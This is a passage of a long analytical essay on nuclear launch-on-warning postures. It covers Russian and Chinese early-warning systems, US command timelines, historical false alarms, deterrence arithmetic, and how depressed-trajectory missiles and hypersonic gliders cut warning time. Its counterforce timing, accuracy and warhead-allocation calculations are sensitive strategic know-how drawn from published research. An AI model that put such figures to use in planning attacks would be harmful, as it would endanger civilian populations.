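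That list may be too favourable. It includes two radars at Armavir, in southern Russia, which Ukrainian drones attacked in May 2024. Podvig wrote in *Russian early-warning radar network in 2026* (August 2026) that the attack appeared to have damaged both and that nobody outside Russia knew whether they were working again. He was also unsure whether a reported attack three days after the one on Armavir had damaged the radar at Orsk. The Armavir radars face south, so their loss would matter more for detecting missiles from the Mediterranean or the Indian Ocean than for detecting ICBMs coming over the Arctic.

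The condition of the satellites is harder to establish. Russia launched six of its current type, called Tundra, between November 2015 and November 2022, and none since. It had planned ten satellites, some in geosynchronous orbit. The Tundra satellites' elongated orbits keep them high over the northern hemisphere for most of each circuit. Podvig reported in *Russia has four operational early-warning satellites of the EKS/Kupol system* (2024) that the first two had worked for about five years each, leaving four working.

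The number of working Russian early-warning satellites then seemed to fall sharply. In *Space segment of Russia's early-warning system seems to be down to three satellites* (2025), Podvig concluded that Cosmos-2546 had stopped working in late 2024. By 28 December 2025 he thought that only Cosmos-2552 might still be working, and in *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system is not in good shape* (2025) he noted that even this satellite had missed an expected orbit correction. However, his overview page lists four satellites that may be operational as of January 2026.

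Podvig made these two judgments a few days apart. He had been counting how many times a day each satellite circled the Earth. A working satellite makes small corrections to keep that number constant, so a steady drift suggests that it has failed. The method had worked well for the previous generation, Oko, whose satellites had to hold position carefully because they looked for missiles against the background of space. Tundra satellites can apparently look straight down at the Earth, so they have more freedom to drift.

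Other satellite watchers gave Podvig evidence that the four satellites might still be working, which he published on 1 January in *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026). Jonathan McDowell noted that the highest points of their orbits had stayed over nearly the same longitudes, while those of the two dead satellites had drifted far away. Scott Tilley found that all four had begun shifting west together around September 2025, which looked like a planned move, and he picked up radio signals consistent with normal operation. Podvig called these arguments fairly convincing but still thought that a healthy satellite in such an orbit should be making regular corrections.

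The evidence better supports a count of four satellites for January 2026. Satellites that broke down separately would be unlikely to start drifting in the same direction at the same time, and dead satellites don't transmit. This evidence shows that the satellites were operating and under control, but not that their infrared sensors worked, because a satellite with a failed sensor could still hold its orbit and transmit.

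It is also weaker evidence for December 2026. Russian strategic nuclear forces' *Blog archive* lists no later launch or failure of a warning satellite, but it also lacks the clearer picture Podvig promised. Cosmos-2541 is now seven years old, Cosmos-2546 six and a half, and Cosmos-2552 five, so three of the four satellites have reached the age at which the first two failed. Russia could easily have fewer than four working by now without anyone outside the country having established it.

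The overview page says four satellites can continuously cover every likely launch area, but suggests that reliable detection would probably need all ten. Podvig thought three might not cover the northern hemisphere very reliably. A single satellite would leave long gaps every day because it cannot stay over the same region.

A disarming strike would be easier to detect than most launches because it would involve many missiles. In *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, Podvig judged the Soviet and Russian network able to detect a massive attack but not dependable for individual launches. The equipment has changed since then, but the distinction still applies. A satellite that misses one missile in three is of little use for detecting a single launch but quite good at detecting an attack with a hundred missiles, unless the attack falls in a gap in satellite coverage.

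### China

For most of its nuclear history, China planned to ride out an attack with a small, hidden force, but that is changing. The Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military, *Annual Report to Congress* (2025), describes progress in 2024 towards what it calls an early warning counterstrike, which is similar to launch on warning.

China probably added two infrared warning satellites in geosynchronous orbit in 2024 and early 2025. According to the department, these satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command center within three to four minutes. Several large radars can then probably confirm the alert, detecting missiles thousands of kilometers away.

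Russia does not seem to have supplied much of China's warning system. President Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build one, but the Transatlantic Leadership Network (2026), a policy research group, finds no visible result of advanced cooperation and notes that China's large radars do not resemble Russia's Voronezh radars.

A country can launch on warning only if its missiles can leave in time. In December 2024 China fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training center, which the Pentagon takes as a sign that it can launch many silo missiles rapidly. China has probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos with solid-fuelled missiles, which need no fuelling before launch. But the Pentagon also reports that corruption in procurement led to faulty lids on some silos. Nobody has published how long a Chinese crew needs between order and launch, so the seven minutes assumed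 for the United States may not apply to China.

Analysts outside the Pentagon broadly accept this account but are less sure how China would use the system. In *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, Cheng (2025) thinks China is likely adopting early warning counterstrike but says it is unclear how much verification leaders would require. China has both satellites and radars, so its leaders could require both to detect an attack before ordering a launch.

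Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, suspect that it does not. They found Chinese military researchers more interested in reacting quickly and in merging data from many sensors, often with machine learning, into a single assessment. Merging can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor and keep the system working if a sensor fails. But if officers see only the combined assessment, they may not know whether satellites and radars each detected the attack or whether one strong false signal dominated the result.

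This is an inference from technical papers and official writing, which may reveal little about the procedures officers actually follow. Richter and Tom say they cannot judge the question with high confidence. Their account of the hardware relies heavily on the Pentagon's report, so the two are not independent confirmation that the system works.

### What each state would detect, and when

The table assumes a 30-minute ICBM flight and a 15-minute SLBM flight. The satellite time for China comes from the Pentagon. The satellite time for Russia assumes that a working Tundra satellite detects a launch as quickly as an American one. Most of the radar times are estimates from the horizon calculation.

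| State | ICBM attack | SLBM attack |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Satellites at minute 1, radars at about minute 10; margin 29 minutes | Satellites at minute 1, radars at about minute 4, perhaps later from the south; margin 14 minutes |
| Russia, with a working satellite in view | Satellites at minute 1, radars at minutes 10 to 15; margin 29 minutes | Satellites at minute 1, radars at about minute 4; margin 14 minutes |
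| Russia, with radars only | Radars at minutes 10 to 15; margin 15 to 20 minutes | Radars at about minute 4; margin 11 minutes |
| China | Satellites at minute 1.5, radars at minutes 10 to 15; margin 28.5 minutes | Satellites at minute 1.5, radars at about minute 4; margin 13.5 minutes |

The range for Russian and Chinese radars accounts for their being closer to the attack's targets than the American radar in Greenland is to the Minuteman fields. A radar that could not detect a missile until the peak of its flight would detect it at minute 15.

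On paper, China now has nearly the same margin as the United States. Its warning system is much newer, though, and no outsider knows how it would perform against hundreds of missiles at once.

### Russia without its satellites

Russia had no working early-warning satellites between January 2015, when it took its last two Oko satellites offline, and that November, when it launched the first Tundra. Its radars still worked, but they would have given much less warning of an ICBM attack than satellites. The Moscow Times (2015) exaggerated when it described Moscow as nearly blind during this period.

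The decision window shows the cost more clearly than the margin does. Assume, as for the United States, four minutes to assess the alarm and seven to send the order and launch:

| Attack | Satellites and radars | Radars only |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM, radar detection at minute 10 | 30 − 1 − 4 − 7 = 18 minutes | 30 − 10 − 4 − 7 = 9 minutes |
| ICBM, radar detection at minute 15 | 18 minutes | 30 − 15 − 4 − 7 = 4 minutes |
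| SLBM, radar detection at minute 4 | 15 − 1 − 4 − 7 = 3 minutes | 15 − 4 − 4 − 7 = 0 minutes |

Losing the satellites would cut the time Russian leaders have to decide on a reply to an ICBM attack by half or more. It would also eliminate the three minutes they would otherwise have to decide in an SLBM attack.

Podvig is less worried than one might expect from these numbers, and writes that Russia depends less on its satellites than the United States does. If Russian leaders would wait for radar confirmation anyway, the satellites give them less extra time. Crews could assess the satellite alarm while they waited for the radars, so if the radars detected the attack at minute 10, the leaders would have 13 minutes, the same as an American president who waited for radar. Without satellites they would have nine, so they would lose four minutes instead of nine.

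They would also lose the cross-check from a second kind of sensor. A second radar can confirm that the first is working, but the same piece of space debris might look like a missile on both. Leaders who had only radar would have to choose between acting on one kind of evidence and waiting for an explosion.

If the United States attacked Russia's silos with SLBMs alone, Russian radars would give 11 minutes of warning, and the Russians would need all of that time to assess the alarm and launch. Bombers, mobile launchers and submarines in port would have the same 11 minutes to get away if nothing had alerted them earlier.

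## Would leaders launch in the minutes that remain?

After detecting an attack, a government that wants to save its silo missiles must decide that the attack is real, reach its leader, choose a response and launch the missiles. The earlier calculations left an American president 18 minutes to decide during an ICBM attack, but they excluded the time needed to find the president and explain the options. Even a president with a few minutes to decide might choose not to launch.

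### The chain, step by step

The best published figures are American, and many of them come from Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a leading critic of launch on warning. Blair (2018) writes in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that warning crews have three minutes from the first sensor reports to judge whether North America seems to be under attack.

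If it does, officers call a conference and add increasingly senior people. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably add the president at once, according to Knight-Boyle. The Pentagon's command center contacts the White House Military Office, which finds the president and connects a secure line. The head of Strategic Command then explains the options, which may take only 30 seconds, according to Blair. In exercises and real incidents, the president's other top advisers often failed to join in time.

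Once the president has chosen, the command center checks the president's identity against a code on a card and sends the launch crews an encrypted order of about 150 characters. The crews compare its codes with those in their safes and turn their keys. The missiles then need a few minutes to climb clear of the explosions.

The table gives a fast and a slow time for each step. In the slow case, the president waits for radar to confirm what the satellites detected.

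| Step | Quick (minutes) | Slow (minutes) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 10 | Satellites alone; radar confirmation |
| Assessment | 3 | 4 | Blair; Union of Concerned Scientists |
| Reaching the president | 1 | 5 | Guesses |
| Briefing | 0.5 | 2 | Blair; guess |
| Authenticating and sending the order | 1 | 2 | Knight-Boyle; Blair |
| Firing | 2 | 3 | Knight-Boyle; worked out from Blair |
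| Climbing to safety | 4 | 4 | Worked out from RAND's seven minutes between decision and high altitude |
| Total | 12.5 | 30 | |

For ICBMs that take 30 minutes to arrive, the decision window is then:

quick case: 30 − 12.5 = 17.5 minutes

slow case: 30 − 30 = 0 minutes

For submarine missiles that reach the silos in 12 minutes, radar confirmation comes at about minute 4, so the slow total falls to 24:

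quick case: 12 − 12.5 = −0.5 minutes

slow case: 12 − 24 = −12 minutes

If an attack reached the silos in 12 minutes, even a president who decided instantly would be slightly too late. The slow case slightly overstates the delay, because crews could assess the satellite data while they waited for the radars.

In the mixed attack that the Scowcroft Commission described, the silos have 30 minutes, but the president and the command posts may have only 12, and the order has to go out before they are hit. In the quick case, that leaves 12 − 1 − 3 − 1 − 0.5 − 1 = 5.5 minutes to decide. In the slow case, time runs out before the briefing ends. A 1981 Pentagon study, published by the National Security Archive (2019), allowed only 3.5 minutes between the first submarine missile leaving the water and the attack on the command system. It found no combination of equipment and procedures fast enough to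 get an order out. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon, also considers an attack aimed at national leaders the most worrying threat to decision time.

### How good are the numbers?

None of these times comes from an official timetable. RAND's seven minutes is a contractor's estimate from 1975. Several publications give nearly the same figures for sending the order and firing, but those figures come from one expert, Blair. The Congressional Research Service (2024) quotes him for the minute or so needed to send the order, and Knight-Boyle cites him for the two minutes needed to fire. Blair had done the job, so his figures deserve some weight.

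An older study by the contractor McDonnell Douglas instead allowed four minutes to decode and transmit the order and another 11 for the crews to carry it out, so that no crew would fire before the others were ready. Using those 15 minutes in the quick case would cut the president's time from 17.5 minutes to 5.5. Blair told the National Security Archive that the study was wrong and that launching took three minutes at most, though 11 may have been the standard in the late 1960s.

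The time needed to reach the president is the least certain number in the table. The president may be asleep, and Blair warns that communications are much less reliable when the president is traveling or being evacuated.

Published estimates of the time left to decide mostly fall between the two extremes. Blair gives six minutes or less, and NTI two or three minutes at best. Much of the disagreement is probably about how long the government would take to confirm that the attack was real.

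A president would also have a lot to decide. The History News Network quotes a briefing in which officers told President Nixon that carrying out the war plan was straightforward and that the hard part was choosing among the many possible responses, perhaps in "no more than a very few" minutes.

### What the United States has said it would do

American governments have kept the ability to launch on warning without promising to use it. In October 1979 the Pentagon added an option to the nuclear war plan for launching the Minuteman force under attack, and during the 1980s it expanded the option to include bombers and submarine missiles.

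In 1981 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 13. Under the directive, the United States would not "rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but it had to leave Soviet planners very uncertain about how it would respond. It also had to be ready to launch its bombers on warning.

The uncertainty was deliberate and predated Reagan's presidency. At a White House meeting in December 1975, Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep Moscow uncertain. Scowcroft, then the national security adviser, thought it was no disadvantage for the United States to look irrational. The Air Force wanted to prove that it could launch on warning by firing a test missile from California in response to data from a warning satellite. The deputy defense secretary cancelled the demonstration, perhaps because it was too controversial.

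President Clinton's directive of November 1997 kept the same balance. According to the summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy Guidance*, the United States would not rely on launch on warning but would stay able to respond promptly, which would complicate an enemy's calculations. Robert Bell of the National Security Council staff went further in an interview that December, reported in *Clinton Issues New Guidelines on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Doctrine* (Cerniello, 1997), saying that American policy was to confirm actual nuclear detonations before retaliating. Taken literally, that rules out launch on warning and leaves launch after attack or riding out.

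The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review returned to the looser wording. It said the United States could launch during an attack but did not depend on doing so, because its forces could withstand a first strike. The missiles remain on alert, and a president may still choose to wait until the attacking warheads land.

Practice has probably favoured launching more than these statements suggest. Blair quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, as saying that commanders never accepted riding out an attack "at the operational level" and built a process that pushed the president to launch before the first warhead arrived. Blair called this "jamming" the president and wrote in 2018 that exercises still included it, although President Obama had told the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning.

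### Russia and China

Russia's nuclear doctrine, which President Putin revised in November 2024, lists the conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. One is reliable data that ballistic missiles have been launched at Russia or its allies. The 2020 version also had this condition, and the revision added reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the border. The doctrine therefore allows launch on warning but leaves the choice to the president.

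Soviet planners once leaned towards riding out an attack. According to the National Security Archive, they thought American forces were too widely dispersed for a pre-emptive strike to work, and Soviet warning systems were too poor for a quick launch. Riding out an attack would also give leaders time to think, and hardened silos made waiting more practical. Podvig told the Archive that a Soviet ICBM could launch within about three minutes of withstanding a nuclear strike, after a 90-second pause and a 60-second launch cycle.

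Experts disagree about whether the Soviet Union later adopted launch on warning. Blair argued that it became central to Soviet and then Russian planning as the sensors improved. Podvig argued in 2019 that the Soviet Union never had such a posture. In October 2018 Putin said that Russia would strike once its warning system had confirmed that missiles were heading for Russian territory, which fits Blair's view of Russia better.

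Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's Academy of Military Science, says that China could fire after confirming an enemy launch but before the warheads arrive, and that this would be consistent with the pledge. That reading is reasonable if the warning is correct, but if the warning is false, China would have used nuclear weapons first while believing that it was retaliating.

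All three governments leave the decision to people. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing a launch (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*).

### Four false alarms

The nearest thing to evidence about how people would behave comes from occasions when the warning was wrong.

On 9 November 1979, someone accidentally fed simulated data into NORAD's computers, and the screens showed a mass Soviet attack. Schaefer (1981) reports in *‘Launch On Warning’* that ten fighters took off and that ICBM crews took their launch keys out of their strongboxes. Other warning systems showed no attack, and officers identified the error within six minutes, which is twice Blair's figure for an assessment.

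On 3 June 1980, the faulty circuit described earlier sent false reports of Soviet missiles to Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The sensors had detected nothing, and officers noticed that the reported numbers of missiles kept changing and differed between command posts. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to find the cause, the same fault produced another alarm, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

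One of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call in the middle of the night reporting 220 Soviet missiles, then another reporting 2,200. He was about to telephone Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. Burr dates this to 1980 but blames the exercise data, while Blair dates it to 1979 and blames a computer chip. June 1980 fits better, because the alarm on 3 June began at 2:26 in the morning, and Hart and Goldwater found that the bad chip was replacing zeros with twos in the missile counts, which could turn a count of zero into 220 or 2,200.

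On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. He doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, did not fully trust the new system and had no confirmation from radar. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust.

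On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising from Norway that looked like a submarine missile. The alert reached President Yeltsin, who reportedly activated the briefcase used to authorize a launch. Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but nobody had told the radar crews.

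These cases suggest that people look hard for reasons to disbelieve a warning. They are weaker evidence about leaders, because only Yeltsin seems to have been involved, and even then the alarm ended before a decision was due. They are also a poor guide to how people would respond to a real attack, because in the first three the sensors disagreed, and in 1983 and 1995 the supposed attack was implausibly small. A thousand missiles tracked by both satellites and radars would be much harder to doubt.

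Brzezinski's case, by contrast, suggests that a leader might launch. He later told Blair that his biggest worry that night had been how to convince a groggy president that the attack was real and needed an immediate nuclear response. If the third call had come a few minutes later, the first adviser to call Carter would have urged him to retaliate.

A president who believed the warning would still have reasons to wait. The submarines at sea would survive, and a quick launch might achieve little. William Odom, a White House military aide, complained in 1979 that the new option sent American missiles against "empty Soviet silos" and some conventional military targets. He added that the missiles' explosions could destroy American warheads arriving in a later, larger strike.

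### Garwin against Iklé and Blair

In Schaefer's summary, Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised several administrations, saw the ability to launch on warning as a necessary deterrent to a Soviet first strike, since an attacker gains nothing by hitting empty silos. The American missiles would not be aimed at Soviet silos, so they would not threaten a first strike. Garwin conceded that even elaborate safeguards would leave some chance of a mistaken launch, but thought the risk worth taking. Harold Brown had made a similar case to Kissinger before becoming defense secretary, arguing that the capability would make an attack on the Minuteman fields "relatively risky and unattractive".

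Fred Iklé, who ran the US arms control agency in the mid-1970s, called the option "accident prone" at the 1975 meeting. Kissinger answered that the command system could be arranged so that missiles never left without the president's authority. That would prevent an unauthorized launch, but not one that the president authorized on bad information. In June 1980, three weeks after the false alarms, Iklé attacked the option again in a *Washington Post* article on the growing risk of war by accident.

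Blair thought a six-minute deadline for deciding whether to launch was "ridiculous". He wanted the United States to give up both launch on warning and the silo missiles that create the pressure for it, and to depend on submarines, which can wait months for orders. The Federation of American Scientists' *De-MIRVing Submarines Cuts the Nuclear Gordian Knot* (1998) argues that American plans to strike Russian forces quickly lead Russia to set its decaying forces to fire on warning. If so, the American posture increases the danger to the United States from a false alarm in Moscow.

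In 1975 RAND analysts took a position between the two. They wanted the United States to develop the capability, so that no attacker could assume the missiles would stay in their silos, but they opposed announcing it as a policy. They also thought saving the ICBMs was not important enough to require such a launch. The 1981 directive took a similar position.

The argument over launch on warning continued after the Cold War. Ford's *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (2010) describes critics who alleged that the United States and Russia had adopted launch on warning in practice, whatever they said, and defenders who replied that the capability helps deter an attack. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *No Launch on Warning* argues that a government could drop the policy at little expense and without changing any of its other assumptions.

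Most of this dispute comes down to two probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose that a nuclear war is equally terrible however it starts. The option is then worth keeping only if:

yearly chance of an attack that it deters > yearly chance of a mistaken launch that it causes

Garwin's side has to show that some attacks would go ahead if the attacker had only submarines and bombers to fear. That is hard to believe for an attack on the United States, since by Blair's estimate the two submarines typically ready to launch in the Pacific could together fire about 200 warheads. The critics have to show that a false alarm could get past two kinds of sensor and several layers of officers. That has never happened, but a few decades without a mistaken launch can't rule out a chance of, say, one in a thousand a year. The critics seem to have the better case for a country with a secure submarine force.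 The choice is harder for a country without one, where the deterrent benefit is larger.

A state that privately decided never to launch on warning would still deter an attack to some extent, because an enemy could not verify that it would wait. But the bluff is convincing only if the missiles are on alert and the crews practise firing them quickly. Those conditions make a mistaken launch possible, so keeping the enemy guessing avoids only part of the danger.

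### How much does a mere chance of launch deter?

Kissinger told the 1975 meeting that the Minuteman force alone could cause 80 million Soviet casualties. Suppose that an attacker accepts this figure and expects to destroy every other American weapon. The only remaining danger is that the president launches the silo missiles in time:

expected casualties = chance of launch × 80 million

| Chance of launch | Attacker's expected casualties |
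|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 million |
| 10% | 8 million |
| 50% | 40 million |

In peacetime almost no gain would be worth 800,000 casualties, so even a one percent chance of launch should deter a government that weighs gains against casualties. The claim that uncertainty deters is sound in those conditions.

It is much less sound in a crisis, when the attacker may fear being struck first. Say that the attacker would suffer 100 million casualties in that case. Waiting is then dangerous too, and striking looks better whenever:

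chance of launch × 80 million < chance of being struck first × 100 million

If the attacker puts the chance of being struck first at 1 percent, a chance of launch above 1.25 percent is enough to deter it. At 40 percent, the chance of launch has to exceed 50 percent. A vague threat that deters on an ordinary day may therefore fail when leaders believe war is coming.

Surviving submarines change the result more than the launch option does. Suppose the submarines would inflict 60 million casualties whatever happened to the silos, and the silo missiles would add another 20 million. Raising the chance of launch from zero to 50 percent would then raise the attacker's expected casualties only from 60 million to 70 million. Even the attacker who sees a 40 percent chance of being struck first would expect fewer casualties from waiting (40 million) than from attacking (at least 60 million).

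These calculations assume that leaders care only about average losses. Many would fear a small chance of losing 80 million people far more than the certainty of losing 800,000, so uncertainty deters more strongly than the table suggests. Deterrence also depends on how likely the attacker thinks a launch is, rather than how likely it actually is. An attacker who had studied the false alarms might expect the president to hesitate, while one who had studied American exercises might expect a launch.

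The attacker can also directly reduce the chance of a launch by shortening the flight. If accurate missiles reach the silos in 12 minutes, even the quickest version of the American chain takes half a minute too long, and the president's willingness to launch would hardly matter.

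## Can faster or less visible weapons remove the warning?

An attacker can cut the defender's warning time by using weapons that arrive sooner or that the defender detects later. Strategists have proposed several, including submarine-launched missiles on flatter paths, hypersonic gliders, cruise missiles, stealth bombers and warheads that travel through orbit. Each would reduce the warning, but each also has drawbacks.

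### A flatter path

A ballistic missile normally follows the path that takes the least energy, which carries it far above the atmosphere. If its target is well within its maximum range, the missile has energy to spare and can fly a lower, shorter path called a depressed trajectory.

Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed Trajectory SLBMs*, calculated how well this would work. They built a computer model of the American Trident II from published data and simulated flights of 1,850 and 3,000 kilometres. The missile's limits were secret, so they compared the stress and heat on each flight with those of an ordinary long-range flight, which the missile had to be able to withstand.

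| Flight | Peak height | Flight time | Typical miss along the flight path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,400 km, standard | 1,340 km | 29 minutes | 0.13 km |
| 1,850 km, depressed | 120 km | 7.2 minutes | 1.3 to 2.4 km |
| 1,850 km, very depressed | 60 km | 7.1 minutes | 4.8 to 7.4 km |
| 3,000 km, depressed | 155 km | 10.1 minutes | 1.1 to 2.0 km |

On a standard path the 1,850-kilometre flight would take 12.5 minutes, so the depressed path saves more than five minutes. An even lower path saves almost no additional time, because the air slows the warhead, and makes the miss distance three or four times as large.

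Accuracy suffers because the warhead comes in at a shallow angle. It spends longer in the atmosphere, where unpredictable winds and changes in air density push it off course. Gronlund and Wright's approximation is:

miss caused by the atmosphere ∝ 1 ÷ sin³(angle of entry)

On the standard long flight, the warhead enters at about 30 degrees and the atmosphere accounts for about 70 metres of the miss. On the 1,850-kilometre depressed flight, it enters at 9 degrees, which multiplies the atmosphere's contribution by (0.5 ÷ 0.156)³ ≈ 33, to about 2.3 kilometres.

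Such a miss hardly matters against parked bombers, because a 100-kiloton explosion can wreck them from three to six kilometres away. Gronlund and Wright concluded that American and former Soviet submarine missiles could attack bomber bases up to about 2,000 kilometres away, and possibly 3,000. They estimated that alert bombers would take off seven to ten minutes after a submarine launched its missiles, so missiles that arrived in seven minutes would catch many of them on the ground. Cavaiola and Dombey had assumed a flatter path like this in their worst case.

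The same miss would leave a silo intact. To threaten silos from a depressed path, the attacker would need a manoeuvring warhead, which can use flaps or fins to steer into a steeper dive once it reaches the atmosphere. The United States had built prototypes in the 1970s and 1980s to get past missile defenses, but had not deployed one on its submarines.

A depressed path also limits how far apart one missile's warheads can land. On a standard flight they can cover an area of about 500 by 150 kilometres, but on a depressed flight only about 170 by 40 kilometres, less than a tenth of the area. That is enough for one air base, but each missile can reach far fewer silos.

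No country would start a war that depended on an untested flight path, and other countries can observe the tests. Gronlund and Wright therefore proposed a ban on test flights that peak below three-quarters of the standard height. Missiles flown within that limit would still take 85 to 90 percent of the usual flight time. The United States had suggested a ban during arms talks in the 1970s, and Mikhail Gorbachev suggested one in 1987, but the two governments never agreed on one.

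### Why the CIA was doubtful

The CIA memorandum *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) had been much more sceptical. It judged that no Soviet submarine missile then in service could fly such a path without changes so extensive that Moscow was unlikely to make them. The oldest, the SS-N-6, had a fixed steering program. The SS-N-8 and SS-N-18 corrected their aim by sighting on a star during flight, which limited how short the flight could be. Even with better steering, an SS-N-8 would have taken more than nine minutes to fly 1,850 kilometres.

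Heat was another obstacle. Soviet designers seemed to allow the inside of a warhead to warm by no more than 5°C as it fell through the atmosphere. In the analysts' simulations, an SS-N-18 warhead warmed by 29°C when it entered at an angle of 10 degrees, and by 57°C at 5 degrees. More insulation would have solved this. But the CIA had never seen the Soviets test a submarine missile with the shortest possible flight time, and it was confident that it would recognize such a test.

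These findings conflict less with Gronlund and Wright's than they seem to. The CIA assessed particular missiles with the computers and warheads they had in 1982, while Gronlund and Wright studied what the rockets could physically do. Gronlund and Wright conceded that reprogramming Soviet missiles might be difficult, and they estimated the accuracy of those missiles by scaling up the Trident's errors. The CIA had better evidence about Soviet missiles, but that evidence is now 44 years old and a poor guide to what Russia and China have today.

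### What better accuracy changed

By the late 1990s the Trident II could threaten silos without a manoeuvring warhead. An American admiral had described tests that halved the missile's typical miss, and Lewis and Postol (1998), in *The Capabilities of Trident against Russian Silo-Based Missiles*, estimated the new figure at about 50 metres. They also estimated that if the missile's path were flattened only slightly, so that warheads re-entered the atmosphere at 25 degrees, half would land within 70 to 80 metres of the target, close enough for a 100-kiloton warhead to have a very good chance of destroying a silo.

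Gronlund and Wright's formula supports the same conclusion. Reducing the angle of entry from 30 to 25 degrees increases the atmosphere's contribution to the miss distance by a factor of about 1.7, compared with 33 for a reduction to 9 degrees. An attacker with a very accurate missile can therefore flatten its path slightly and still hit silos.

But a slightly flattened path saves less time. Lewis and Postol calculated flights of about 14 minutes from the North Atlantic to the nearest Russian silo fields and 17 minutes to the farthest. Some flights from the Pacific took 21 minutes. They assumed Russia would need five to eight minutes to detect the attack, send an order and launch, which would leave at least six minutes to decide before the nearest silos were hit. A missile could reach Moscow in nine and a half minutes, however, so leaders there would have only one to five minutes to decide.

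They worried that Russia might be unable to launch in time, partly because its radars would miss some missiles fired from the Pacific. They suggested that the United States supply sensors for better Russian warning satellites. Russia has since built its own new radars and satellites, although the satellites are in doubtful condition.

Even an attacker using only submarine missiles could not both launch them all at once and have them all land at once. In Lewis and Postol's example, the farthest silos would have 17 − 9.5 = 7.5 minutes after the first explosion before they were hit. This is the same kind of gap that the Scowcroft Commission described, but less than half as long.

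### Ten minutes to the most inland targets?

Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026), an essay on whether AI could make a disarming strike practical, puts the flight time of a submarine missile at ten minutes even for the most inland targets, 3,000 kilometres away. Gronlund and Wright's model gives almost exactly that time. But on that path the warhead would typically miss by one or two kilometres, so the ten minutes apply to air bases and other soft targets. Silos would take longer unless the attacker had manoeuvring warheads. Interpolating between two of Lewis and Postol's flights, of 2,237 and 3,654 kilometres, gives the time for an accurate flight over 3,000:

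9.5 + (3,000 − 2,237) ÷ (3,654 − 2,237) × (13.6 − 9.5) ≈ 11.7 minutes

The correction is under two minutes, but the time available to save the silo missiles is so short that two minutes matter.

Pimpale also gives a flight time of less than five minutes for targets near the coast. That may be possible, but probably not with a full load of warheads. The Trident II's engines burn for about 170 seconds. Gronlund and Wright estimated that the missile then needs about 15 seconds to release each warhead and must release the last one at least 90 seconds before impact. A five-minute flight would leave 300 − 170 − 90 = 40 seconds, enough to release two or three of eight warheads.

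### One missile at a time

A submarine cannot fire all its missiles at once. Each launch removes tens of tonnes from the boat, lets water into the empty tube and disturbs the hull, so the boat has to stabilize before the next one. The CIA estimated that Soviet submarines needed four to five minutes to fire 12 missiles and six to seven to fire 16, or roughly one every 25 seconds. In August 1991, the Soviet submarine Novomoskovsk beat that estimate by firing 16 missiles in just under four minutes.

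The first launch alerts the defender, so the target of the last missile gets extra warning:

margin = time between first and last launch + flight time − detection delay

If the flight takes seven minutes and firing takes four to seven, that margin is 10 minutes (4 + 7 − 1) to 13 minutes (7 + 7 − 1). A missile launched at the start on a standard 12.5-minute path would give its target 11.5 minutes. For the last targets, the time spent firing can therefore offset all the time the attacker saved by flattening the path.

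The attacker could fly the early missiles on slower paths so that all the warheads arrived together. That would hide the order of firing from anyone counting explosions, but it would not shorten the time between the first launch and the last arrival.

Using more submarines and firing only a few missiles from each would shorten the time needed to launch the attack. But aiming two warheads at each of the 450 American silos takes 900 warheads, or about 113 missiles carrying eight apiece. If each submarine fired only two missiles, the attacker would need 57 submarines. The United States has 14 missile submarines, and no other navy has anywhere near 57. The CIA also pointed out that more submarines would be easier to detect on the way.

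### Hypersonic gliders

A boost-glide weapon rises on a rocket as a ballistic missile does, but it drops back into the upper atmosphere early and glides the rest of the way at more than five times the speed of sound (Mach 5). Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, simulated a glider and a ballistic warhead of the same weight on the same rocket. Over intercontinental distances, the glider arrived a little sooner than the warhead on a standard path but later than the warhead on a depressed one, although officials and journalists often describe gliders as faster than existing missiles. The glider lost time because of drag, which slows a glider that starts at 6 kilometres a second to half that speed after 6,000 kilometres.

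In *Hypersonic Weapons* (2023), Wright and Tracy later compared gliders with manoeuvring ballistic warheads on moderately depressed paths, at distances up to 3,000 kilometres. A glider that slowed to Mach 5 before its final dive took about 20 percent longer than the warhead to fly 1,000 kilometres, and about 30 percent longer to fly 2,000 or 3,000. Faster gliders did better but were still slower than the warheads beyond 2,000 kilometres. These results depend on data from an American glider that flew in 2010 and 2011. A better design would lose less speed, but it would still have to push through air that a ballistic warhead mostly avoids.

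The manoeuvring warhead that outperformed the glider is the type Gronlund and Wright thought an attacker would need against silos. Such warheads are less unusual now than they were in 1992. In the 2000s the United States flight-tested a manoeuvring version of a Trident warhead for a planned non-nuclear missile. Russia's Kinzhal, a shorter-range missile launched from aircraft, also steers with fins as it descends.

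Gliders do not escape satellites either. The rocket that launches a glider is as bright as any other, and the glider's surface gets hot enough to glow strongly in the infrared. Tracy and Wright calculated that even the older American warning satellites could detect a typical intercontinental glider for the first 19 minutes of its glide, which cover about three-quarters of its maximum glide range.

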